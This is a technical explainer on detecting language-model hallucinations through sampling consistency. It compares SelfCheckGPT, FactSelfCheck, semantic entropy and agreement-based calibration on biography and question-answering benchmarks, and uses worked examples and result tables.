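The model writes the draft at temperature 0 and then answers the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1. In the version that worked best, a language model acts as the judge. It receives one resample and one sentence from the draft, and answers yes or no to the question "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" It does this for every pairing of sentence and resample. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1, and the rare reply that is neither counts as 0.5. The score of sentence i is the average over the N resamples:

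$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

Here x is the result for sentence i and resample n. The score is 0 if every resample supports the sentence and 1 if none does. The user chooses the score above which to flag a sentence.

This example uses the sentence "Elspeth Carnoy was born in Dundee in 1904 and studied botany at Glasgow" and the five resamples from the first section.

| Resample | Birthplace | Year | University | Supports the sentence? | Result |
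|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dundee | 1904 | Glasgow | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | Dundee | 1907 | Glasgow | No | 1 |
| 3 | Dundee | 1907 | Edinburgh | No | 1 |
| 4 | Dundee | 1911 | Glasgow | No | 1 |
| 5 | Dundee | 1904 | Glasgow | Yes | 0 |

The score is 3/5, or 0.6. A rule that flags a sentence when at least three of five resamples disagree would flag this one. The flag covers the whole sentence, although all five resamples agree about Dundee and four agree about Glasgow.

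The judge has an easier task than a fact-checker, because it only has to compare two texts and doesn't need to know when Carnoy was born. But it still has to understand what it reads. Manakul and colleagues found that neither a smaller version of GPT-3 nor LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, could make the comparison reliably.

Two other versions replace the judge and use less compute. The entailment version uses a small classifier trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It ignores the "neither" option and scores the sentence by the probability of contradiction relative to implication, averaged over the resamples. The word-count version counts how often each word of the sentence occurs in the resamples and the draft, and scores the sentence by its rarest word. In the example, "1904" is rarer than "Dundee", so the year would decide the score. This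 version needs no further model calls once the resamples exist, but an unusual synonym can score as badly as a wrong date.

### What five samples can catch

The result depends on how often the model repeats a claim. Suppose each resample supports the claim with probability p. The resamples are independent draws from the same prompt, so the chance that at least three of five disagree is

$$P(\text{flag}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(1-p)^k\,p^{5-k}$$

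The check flags a false claim about 94% of the time if the model repeats it in 20% of samples, but about 1% of the time if the model repeats it in 90%. The last column below applies the same majority rule to 20 resamples, so at least 11 must disagree with a claim for the check to flag it.

| Share of resamples that support the claim | Flagged with 5 resamples | Flagged with 20 resamples |
|---|---|---|
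| 20% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 40% | 68% | 76% |
| 60% | 32% | 13% |
| 70% | 16% | 2% |
| 90% | 1% | Almost never |

The same formula applies to true claims, so a true claim that appears in 40% of the resamples is as likely to be flagged as a false claim that appears equally often.

Extra resamples give a better estimate of p but don't change p. They make the check more reliable for claims that the model usually drops or usually keeps. They also make the check more likely to pass a self-consistent error, which is a wrong answer that the model repeats in every resample.

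Some systems apply the same majority rule to a short answer as a whole. One baseline in *Do I Really Know?* (2026) generates an answer at temperature 0, draws k more at temperature 1, and returns the first answer if at least half of the others name the same person, place or thing. Otherwise the model abstains. The judge that compares the answers is instructed to ignore factual correctness and check only whether they match.

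### The test on GPT-3 biographies

Manakul and colleagues had no standard set of hallucinations to test on, so they made one. They chose 238 subjects, mostly people, from a collection of Wikipedia opening paragraphs, sampling only from the longest fifth of the articles to avoid very obscure subjects. GPT-3 wrote a Wikipedia-style passage about each, and annotators judged 516 of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 631 partly wrong and 761 entirely made up. The main test counted both kinds of error as false, or 73% of the sentences.

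The harder test left out the 32 passages that were entirely made up and counted only made-up sentences as false. The remaining passages had 1,632 sentences, about 30% of them false. The table gives AUC-PR on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the correlation between a passage's average score and the average human mark for its sentences, also multiplied by 100.

| | False sentences | Harder subset | True sentences | Correlation for whole passages |
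|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's token probabilities (best measure in each column) | 87.5 | 38.9 | 54.0 | 57.8 |
| Word-count version | 85.6 | 41.0 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
| Entailment version | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
| Yes/no judge | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 | 78.3 |
| Yes/no judge with a Wikipedia paragraph instead of resamples | 93.6 | 65.3 | 73.1 | 85.9 |

The score of 93.4 is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would score 73.0 on this test. The harder subset is a better guide to ordinary use, where a mostly correct answer contains a few invented claims. The judge scored 53.2 on that subset, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

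The token-probability baseline matters because it takes almost no extra computation for anyone who can see the probabilities. On the main test, its best measure was the probability of a sentence's least likely token. The word-count version of SelfCheckGPT didn't beat this, so resampling justified the extra computation on that test only when a good judge or entailment model was used to evaluate the results. For ranking whole passages, even the word-count version did better than the probabilities.

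For the last row of the table, Manakul and colleagues gave the same judge the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the 20 resamples. The score on the main test barely changed, but the score on the harder subset rose by 12 points and the passage correlation rose from 78.3 to 85.9. The resamples were thus nearly as good as a real reference for finding false sentences when most sentences were false, but much worse for finding the invented claims in a partly accurate passage.

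The best results came from using ChatGPT as the judge, not from GPT-3 checking itself. Checking all 1,908 sentences against 20 resamples takes 38,160 yes/no questions, which cost about $20 with ChatGPT and $200 with GPT-3 at the prices of the time. Manakul and colleagues therefore compared the two judges with only four resamples. The correlation was 76.5 with ChatGPT and 73.1 with GPT-3, and the two gave different verdicts in 18% of cases, so the judge's reading errors add to the uncertainty from the model's memory.

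Cutting the resamples from 20 to four lowered the correlation only from 78.3 to 76.5. A later paper, *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), also found that the first few resamples provide most of the benefit. It tested a version of SelfCheckGPT that turns the draft into multiple-choice questions and answers them from the resamples. On web questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, AUC-PR was 0.51 with five resamples and 0.50 with 20, while the time rose from 29 to 62 seconds.

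### True details that the resamples leave out

The judge may answer no because a resample contradicts the sentence or because it doesn't mention the subject. The score treats both as evidence against the sentence, and this is the main source of false alarms.

Suppose Carnoy joined a botanical society in 1931, and the model would give the right year every time someone asked. A biography has room for only some of what the model knows, so the model might mention the society in 40% of its attempts. When the draft mentions it, a typical set of five resamples contains two that support the sentence and three that leave the society out. The score is 0.6, and the majority rule flags a true sentence. This would happen in 68% of such cases, as the table above shows. For an open-ended prompt, the score therefore depends on how prominent a fact is as well as how sure the model is of it.

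In principle, the entailment version is less affected by this because it ignores the "neither" option. But a resample that omits the subject still produces a score, which depends on the ratio of two small probabilities and may mean very little.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, found that ignoring omissions altogether made detection worse. They tested five models on two kinds of prompt, one asking for biographies and the other for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. One score gave a claim credit only when a resample implied it, so omissions counted against the claim. Another gave credit whenever a resample didn't contradict the claim, so omissions didn't count against it. A third left out the "neither" option, as SelfCheckGPT's entailment version does. The first score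 was better than the other two at ranking false claims above true ones in all ten combinations of model and prompt type.

A likely reason is that models mention well-known facts more often and are usually right about them. A claim that appears in only one biography out of ten is often made up. Omission from the other samples is therefore useful evidence of an error on average, though relying on it also flags many true details.

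The advantage of penalising omissions was less consistent for whole answers. On biographies, the average score that penalised omissions correlated at 0.56 to 0.73 with the share of correct claims, compared with 0.36 to 0.56 for the score that excused them. On the science and geography prompts, scores based on non-contradiction did best, though the correlations were weaker. A prompt asking for some facts about a mountain leaves open which facts to give, so the resamples may differ mostly in what they include.

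### Checking one fact at a time

SelfCheckGPT scores whole sentences, so one error also counts against everything else in the sentence. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) splits the text into subject-relation-object facts, such as "Elspeth Carnoy, year of birth, 1904". In the version that did best on the GPT-3 biographies, the judge checks each fact against each resample, and the fact's score is the share of resamples that don't support it. Another version, which needs less computation, extracts facts from the resamples as well and counts exact matches.

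One example is a GPT-3 passage about Kenan Hasagić, a Bosnian goalkeeper. One sentence stated that he had played for Bosnia and Herzegovina and made his debut in 2011. He did play for the national team, but his debut was in 2003. SelfCheckGPT gave the sentence a score of 0.9, flagging the whole sentence as likely false. FactSelfCheck gave the country 0.05 and the year 0.85, so a reader could see that the year needed checking.

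On the GPT-3 biographies, FactSelfCheck had an AUC-PR of 93.4 for single facts, compared with 86.2 for SelfCheckGPT. To include SelfCheckGPT, Sawczyn and colleagues had to give each fact the average score of the sentences containing it, so the comparison favours their own method, FactSelfCheck. For whole sentences, SelfCheckGPT scored slightly higher, with 93.6 to FactSelfCheck's 92.5.

The counts behind the fact-level result are more useful than the AUC-PR. GPT-4o compared 5,488 facts with the real Wikipedia biographies and found support for 1,783.

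| | False facts flagged (of 3,705) | True facts flagged (of 1,783) |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 3,503 (95%) | 1,213 (68%) |
| FactSelfCheck | 3,530 (95%) | 832 (47%) |

FactSelfCheck removed about a third of the false alarms without missing more errors, but it still flagged nearly half of the true facts, partly because of its threshold. Sawczyn and colleagues used 0.3, the value that gave the best balance of precision and recall on the same data, so a true fact missing from more than six of 20 resamples gets flagged. A higher threshold would flag fewer true facts but miss more false ones. GPT-4o may also have marked some true facts as false because they were absent from the Wikipedia text. Flags on these facts count as correct in the table, so both methods may be less precise than they look.

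Telling a model which facts to fix helped it more than telling it which sentences to fix. Sawczyn and colleagues asked GPT-4o to correct the GPT-3 passages from memory. After correction, Wikipedia supported 23% of the sentences when GPT-4o had no list of errors, 25% with a list of suspect sentences, and 31% with a list of suspect facts. Most sentences were still unsupported, because finding an error doesn't give a model knowledge that it lacks.

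Sawczyn and colleagues also tested both methods on 460 answers to more varied questions, written by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Only 22% of the sentences contained an error, and SelfCheckGPT's AUC-PR was 46.9, compared with 93.6 on the biographies. Much of the drop comes from the lower share of false sentences, which also lowered the chance score from 73.0 to 21.7. The entailment version scored 32.6, much worse than the judge. The best FactSelfCheck version, which counts exact matches, scored 48.5. The version of GPT-3.5 that wrote some of the drafts was no longer available, so the resamples for those came from a later version. This may have added disagreements unrelated to truth, and anyone checking an old answer from a commercial model faces the same difficulty.

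More resamples lowered AUC-PR on this second set. Sawczyn and colleagues suggest that the scores became better calibrated, which AUC-PR doesn't measure. But AUC-PR depends only on how a detector ranks the sentences, so better calibration alone can't lower it. A possible cause is that a score based on one or two resamples takes only a few values, so many sentences tie and AUC-PR depends on how the calculation treats ties.

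### Newer models and what a check costs

Bouchard and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on recent systems, covering Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, two versions of GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 4. Each model wrote a draft and ten fresh samples for each of 900 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the drafts into claims and judged 65% to 79% of them to be supported by Wikipedia.

The table gives approximate numbers of generations and comparisons for a draft with 25 claims in five sentences. The generations, including the resamples, are calls to a large model, while a small entailment classifier makes the comparisons. The AUROC columns average the best score in each family over the five models.

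| What the method compares | Generations | Comparisons | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence with each resample | 10 | 50 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Each claim with each resample | 11 | 250 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Claims from all the answers, linked in a network | 31 | 750 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Answers to a separate question about each claim | 176 | 125 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

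Splitting the draft into claims takes one more generation than sentence checking and clearly improves results, although the sentence and claim figures aren't strictly comparable because a sentence counts as wrong if any part of it is. The network method ranks a claim by its position among all the claims and answers it connects to. It used about three times as much computation as the direct comparison and did no better overall. The last row covers methods such as semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers to a question vary in meaning. These methods used the most computation and were the least accurate in this test.

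An AUROC of 0.77 is high enough to help decide which claims to check first, but too low to settle whether a claim is true. The science and geography results are lower, even though Bouchard and colleagues chose the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles. They warn that the results may not carry over to less documented subjects, where models hallucinate more.

Again, using more than five resamples made little difference. With five, claim checking would need about six generations for this draft and 125 comparisons by the small classifier. A typical GPT-3 passage had eight sentences and 23 facts, so with 20 resamples and a large model as the judge, SelfCheckGPT needs about 160 judge calls and FactSelfCheck about 470. The version of FactSelfCheck that counts exact matches needs only about 30 calls. Its AUC-PR for single facts on the GPT-3 biographies was 88.0. These call counts exclude the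 calls that produce the resamples.

The scores can also be used to edit the answer. Bouchard and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring claims, and a model can then rebuild the text from the rest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, removing half of the claims raised the share that were correct from 72% to about 90%. At those rates, a draft with 72 correct claims and 28 wrong ones would keep about 45 correct and five wrong, losing 82% of its errors but also 38% of its correct claims. Some of those correct claims would probably be removed only because the resamples happened to omit them. Bouchard and colleagues add that readers may trust the shorter text too much, because it no longer shows where the model was unsure.

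Mathematics produces a different kind of false alarm. Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026), in *SelfCheck-Eval*, had GPT-4o solve 998 competition problems five times each, then checked one solution per problem against the others. Annotators found only 137 of the checked solutions fully correct. The detectors caught wrong solutions well but struggled to recognise right ones, and further training on mathematical data didn't solve this. Correct solutions can look inconsistent because they take different routes to the same answer. Consistency checks also rely on the right answer being the model's most common one, which it often isn't on hard questions. If the model solves a problem in only 30% of its attempts, three or four of the five resamples will typically contain other answers, and a majority rule would reject the correct solution 84% of the time.

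Very small models weaken the signal further. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 150 questions each. Agreement among five resamples had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.69 for asking the model to rate its confidence in each claim. Semantic entropy did slightly worse than chance, because the models tended to repeat the same popular misconceptions but phrased correct answers in varied ways. The 50 science questions come from a benchmark designed to elicit misconceptions, so they are an unusually hard test for consistency. Cherif also tried sending low-risk questions to a detector that needs less computation, which cut average computation by a factor of about 1.7. This routing had an AUROC of 0.63, no better than using agreement among resamples for every question.

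The best method depends on the model and the task. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's output. They used four models and four dataset settings, and no method was best in all of them, though methods that combine several signals did well in most settings. Asking a model for its confidence takes less compute than resampling, but the answer may reflect a learned way of talking about certainty more than what the model knows. Because the two methods can make different mistakes, it makes sense to use both when there is enough compute.

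## Measuring disagreement claim by claim in biographies (semantic entropy)

SelfCheckGPT flags some true details only because the other biographies it samples leave them out. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by turning each claim in a biography into questions and sampling several answers to each question. Their method therefore combines factored verification with sampling consistency.

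A simpler design would have the model rewrite each sentence of the biography several times, given the text before it. Farquhar and colleagues found that this produces variation that doesn't reflect uncertainty about the facts. After a sentence about Elspeth Carnoy's birth, one sample might describe her family and another her profession, even though the model may be able to state both correctly. Asking a question fixes the topic, so the remaining differences are more likely to concern the answer.

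### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Answers can differ in wording and still mean the same thing, as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" do. Farquhar and colleagues therefore group the sampled answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. A language model or a small entailment classifier judges this from the question and both answers, because the word "Paris" asserts nothing by itself. The program compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches.

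Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the clusters:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here p_i is the probability of cluster i. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked for Carnoy's year of birth, and gives 1904 six times, 1907 three times and 1911 once. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm. Ten answers that agree give 0, and ten that all differ give 2.30.

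The example uses the discrete version of the measure, in which p_i is the share of answers in the cluster. The standard version instead adds up the probabilities the model gave to the wording of each answer. The two performed about equally well. Farquhar and colleagues used the discrete version for GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't offer its token probabilities at the time.

Clustering can wrongly separate or merge answers. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the program made two clusters and flagged a correct answer. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the paper, describes the opposite mistake in its blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Asked what encephalitis inflames, a model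 answered both "brain" and "central nervous system", and the software treated these as the same answer, although the difference matters here.

### Scoring one claim

For a biography, a language model splits the text into claims. It then receives each claim with the text that came before it and writes three questions that the claim might answer. The prompt asks for varied questions with short answers, and tells the model to avoid yes/no questions and specific facts from the claim. Farquhar and colleagues ran this prompt twice per claim to get six questions, because the questions sometimes didn't cover an obvious part of the claim.

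The model that wrote the biography then answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. Its prompt contains the user's request and the biography up to that point, but not the claim. The entropy for a question covers the three new answers and the original claim, and the claim's score is the average over its questions. For the claim that Carnoy was born in 1904, three of the questions might go like this:

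| Question | New answers | Clusters, with the claim included | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what year was Carnoy born? | 1904, 1907, 1907 | 2 and 2 | 0.69 |
| In what decade was she born? | 1900s, 1900s, 1900s | 4 | 0 |
| What age did she reach in 1930? | 26, 23, 26 | 3 and 1 | 0.56 |

The average is 0.42. The question about the decade lowers it because 1904 and 1907 fall in the same decade, even though the model's answers differ on the year. Farquhar and colleagues describe poorly targeted questions as the main source of error in the procedure.

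GPT-4 also often declined to answer. Three refusals would form a single cluster and look like agreement, so the program sets the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contain a word such as "unknown" or "unclear".

Including the original claim helps reveal when the model has understood a question in a different sense from the biography. But entropy measures how much the answers vary, not whether they support the claim. The table shows the possible results for the question about the year if the draft says 1904.

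| New answers | Answers that contradict the claim | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1904, 1904, 1904 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| 1904, 1904, 1907 | 1 of 3 | 0.56 |
| 1904, 1907, 1907 | 2 of 3 | 0.69 |
| 1907, 1907, 1907 | 3 of 3 | 0.56 |
| 1907, 1911, 1912 | 3 of 3 | 1.39 |

Semantic entropy gives a claim the same fairly low score whether all three answers contradict it in the same way or two of the three support it. But a retrieval failure should produce the first pattern, such as three answers of 1907 when the claim gives another year, and Chain-of-Verification's cross-check would flag it. Counting the contradictions as well would not require more answers from the model.

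The procedure uses a lot of computation. The biographies in the experiment averaged about 440 characters and seven claims, so checking each one took about 130 short answers, plus the prompts that generated the questions. For a single short question, OATML estimates that the method uses roughly ten times the compute of a plain answer.

### The test on GPT-4's biographies

Farquhar and colleagues randomly picked 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but not much other coverage online. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote a biography of each. The researchers split the biographies into 150 claims, checked each by hand, and found 45 false.

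The researchers compared semantic entropy with two baselines. For the simpler one, they gave GPT-4 the preceding text and the claim, and asked whether the claim was likely to be true. The other adapted P(True), the score that Kadavath and colleagues used. GPT-4 received a question, the newly sampled answers under the label "brainstormed ideas", and the original answer, and was asked whether the original was true. The researchers repeated this ten times and used the share of yes answers as the score.

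Semantic entropy had a clearly higher AUROC than either baseline. It also had a higher AURAC, the area under the rejection-accuracy curve. AURAC measures the accuracy of the claims that remain after the most suspicious ones are rejected, averaged over every possible cutoff. P(True) used the same kind of resampled answers, so resampling alone can't explain why semantic entropy scored higher. Counting the clusters worked better than asking GPT-4 to weigh the same evidence alongside the original answer.

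The advantage held only for light filtering, however. Semantic entropy left the most accurate set of claims until the user had rejected about 20% of them, after which P(True) was slightly ahead. Since 45 of the 150 claims were false, removing every error would require rejecting at least 30% of them, which is in the range where P(True) did better.

The sample is also small. With 45 false claims and 105 true ones, an AUROC of 0.8 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08, or more if errors in the same biography tend to occur together.

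A larger test on newer models supports the ranking. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, checked 7,407 claims that DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote about subjects with Wikipedia pages, drawn from FActScore and PopQA. On average, 28% of DeepSeek's claims and 25% of Gemini's were false. They tested discrete semantic entropy, adapted to long answers, and their new measure, SeSE. The table gives the AUROC on each collection of subjects.

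| | DeepSeek, FActScore | DeepSeek, PopQA | Gemini, FActScore | Gemini, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model states its confidence afterwards | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| SeSE | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

P(True) came closer to semantic entropy than SelfCheckGPT did. The SelfCheckGPT scores look low next to the 0.72 to 0.79 that Bouchard and colleagues got on biographies by comparing each claim directly with whole resamples. Part of semantic entropy's lead here may come from how Zhao and colleagues set up SelfCheckGPT, though the two studies also used different models, subjects and judges.

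### Confabulation

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation: answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. OATML's simple test is to ask the question again with a different seed and see whether the answer changes.

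The term "confabulation" excludes errors that a model makes consistently, including misconceptions learned from its training data and systematic mistakes in reasoning. It also excludes false statements that a model produces because training rewarded them. All of these can look like confabulation to a reader who sees only one answer. Farquhar and colleagues think these errors have different causes and need different remedies, and they say that semantic entropy doesn't guarantee factuality.

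The experiments nevertheless counted every wrong answer as an error to catch, whatever its cause. Besides the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues tested one-sentence answers from six open models on five sets of questions about trivia, biology, web searches, general knowledge and school mathematics. They removed the passages that normally come with some questions, so the models had to answer from memory. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy computed over wordings instead of meanings. A classifier trained on the models' internal states scored 0.687, even though it had seen labelled examples.

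The classifier could in principle detect consistent errors as well as arbitrary ones, but it still did worse. Farquhar and colleagues infer from this that confabulations are a main category of error. This is weak evidence, since the classifier may have been a poor detector of both kinds.

Semantic entropy's lead over P(True) has also been less stable on newer models. Zhao and colleagues tested similar question types on two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models. P(True) had the higher average AUROC on three of the four, by 0.03 to 0.06, while semantic entropy led by 0.03 on Llama 3.1 70B. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size and suggested it might become more competitive, but in these tests it trailed only on the largest model.

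### What the question gives away

A question built from a claim has to reveal part of the claim to identify what it is asking about. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" doesn't reveal the answer, but she is also a comedian, a writer, a presenter and a singer, so the model can give five different correct answers, which makes the entropy high even though the claim is true. The question "What was Katherine Ryan's relation to the profession of acting?" has only one sensible answer, but its wording reveals that answer.

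This is one reason questions about separate claims did so badly in their comparison. Questions built from whole sentences did better in seven of the ten combinations of model and subject matter, even though sentences are harder to judge. A sentence that lists all of Ryan's professions leads naturally to a question about all of them, which has one complete answer.

Their setup also differed from the original in ways that probably lowered the scores. They asked one question per claim instead of six, and their claims were smaller than those of Farquhar and colleagues, which often contained several facts. They compared the new answers only with each other, not with the original claim, so a draft that said 1904 would look reliable if the model consistently answered 1907. The low scores are therefore evidence against asking one question per small claim, but weaker evidence against the full procedure,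 which Zhao and colleagues found to work well.

Questions with several right answers are a problem for semantic entropy even without a draft. In one test in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), its score fell from 78.5 to 73.1 out of 100 as the researchers added questions with two, four and six correct answers. Many claims in biographies answer questions of this kind, such as which books someone wrote or where they worked.

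As in Chain-of-Verification, a question can also leak part of the draft through what it assumes. The model may then repeat a mistake across samples, making it look like something the model knows. Suppose the draft says that Carnoy studied at Glasgow, when she studied at Leeds. The question "Which Scottish university did she attend?" leaves a guessing model only a few choices, and it may pick Glasgow most of the time. *If We May De-Presuppose*, a 2025 paper on claim verification, proposes breaking a claim into small questions that assume nothing about the answer. It reports better verification with such questions, but its authors didn't check by hand that the questions were free of assumptions.

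The draft also influences the answers through the text that precedes the claim. Farquhar and colleagues include all of that text in the prompt, partly because a question about where "she" went next makes no sense without it. If an earlier sentence wrongly places Carnoy in Glasgow, answers to a later question about her first employer will tend to name Glasgow employers, perhaps the same one each time. The factored version of Chain-of-Verification avoids this by leaving out the whole draft, so its questions have to make sense by themselves.

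Recent evidence suggests that earlier errors make later ones harder to detect. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In runs of consecutive false claims, entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims than for the first. In the largest model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. The later claims were also nearly four times as common as the first ones (10,900 against 2,858), so a threshold set to catch the first error in a run would miss many of the others.

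We would expect this if a model answers as though its own earlier error were true. Claims later in a run might also be of a kind the model consistently gets wrong, whatever the context. Asking the same questions with and without the preceding text would separate the two explanations. Until someone does that, it seems safer to give the model only the text it needs to understand the question.

### Later versions of the measure

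Most later work changes how the program groups the answers. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out that the result can depend on the order in which the program reads the answers. For example, under the looser matching rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies, two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other, so "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998". If "1998" comes first, the other two join its cluster and the entropy is 0. If "1998" comes last, the full dates are already in separate clusters, "1998" joins one of them, and the entropy is 0.64.

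Li and Du replace the clusters with a network that links similar answers more strongly. An answer can belong partly to several groups. They then use Rényi entropy, a family of measures with an adjustable setting for how much rare answers count relative to common ones. They report more stable results than earlier methods on short questions, especially with few samples.

SeSE keeps more of the structure among the answers. For a long text, it links each claim to the resampled answers that support it, then looks for the nested grouping that describes this network most compactly. Claims in densely connected parts of the network get low scores, while those at the edge get high ones. SeSE compares claims with whole answers, so it needs no questions and avoids the leaks described above. It beat discrete semantic entropy in all four tests in the table, by 0.01 to 0.06. Zhao and colleagues found that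 nine or ten resamples worked best for long texts and adding more didn't always help.

Another variant, *AGSC* (2026), clusters the content of whole biographies by meaning and combines the uncertainty of the clusters into one score per biography. The score helps to decide whether to trust a biography but not which claim to correct.

All of these variants need the samples to differ when the model is unsure. According to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), models trained to follow instructions may give answers that vary little in meaning even when they are uncertain, which leaves the entropy close to zero. The paper's remedy is further training that makes the samples more varied, but a user who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't apply it.

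### How well agreement predicts accuracy

An entropy of 0.90 is not a probability of error. To test whether agreement can serve as one, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, sampled 50 answers to each question from five commercial models. They used GPT-5.4 to group the answers by meaning and measured confidence as the share of answers in the largest group. That share would be 0.6 for the ten answers about Carnoy's birth.

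They compared this share with accuracy using the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sorted the questions into ten bands by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of questions in each band. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. The table shows the results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard.

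| | Accuracy | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, sampled agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Agreement was better calibrated than the models' stated confidence for four of the five models, and in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. Wang and colleagues counted a stated confidence as 100% when their program couldn't read it, which may have made stated confidence look somewhat worse calibrated than it was.

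Even so, a user who read 80% agreement as an 80% chance of being right would be badly misled. The error was at least 0.17 in every combination, and between 0.44 and 0.67 on Humanity's Last Exam. On SimpleQA, Claude's most common answer made up 83.5% of its samples on average, but its accuracy was only 48.2%. Even if all its samples agreed on every question it got right, its most common answer to the others must have averaged at least 68% of the samples.

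Programs usually measure agreement as the share of samples that give the most common answer, which causes a small part of the error. Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%. In ten samples, one answer will usually come out ahead by chance, and the leading answer's share averages 62%. Wang and colleagues remove this bias by choosing the most common answer from half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. The table uses this version. With 50 samples per question, the correction lowered the calibration error by only 0.006 to 0.020, so nearly all of the remaining gap comes from models whose samples agree more often than they are right.

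Agreement can still help rank claims, but a cutoff that works for one model may fail for another. A rule that accepts answers with at least 80% agreement has to be tested for each model on questions with known answers, preferably on the kind of claims the model will write.

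## Errors that the model repeats in every sample

A check that looks for disagreement between samples can't flag a wrong answer that the model gives every time. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an example in which ChatGPT said in all three samples that 3691 isn't a prime number, and named false factors such as 7 and 13. The model correctly said yes when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are one and itself, so rephrasing the question exposed an error that resampling would have missed.

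### Defining and counting repeated errors

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines these errors with a test that a program can run. The model answers a question at temperature 0. If the answer is wrong, the model answers 15 more times at temperature 0.5, and an entailment classifier checks whether all 16 answers mean the same thing. The error is self-consistent if they do and inconsistent if even one differs. For example, suppose the model is asked when Elspeth Carnoy was born, and the correct year is 1907. If it answers 1904 all 16 times, the error is self-consistent, but if it answers 1904 15 times and 1911 once, the error is inconsistent.

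A lower sampling temperature makes the most likely answer even more likely. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-word answer a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2. At temperature 1, all 15 resamples repeat the error about 4% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all 15 repeat it about 40% of the time. Some errors that repeat in every sample at a low temperature would therefore show up as disagreement at temperature 1, the setting SelfCheckGPT uses. Errors like this one are common. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that nine Qwen and Llama models gave the correct concept a probability of at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of their hallucinated answers.

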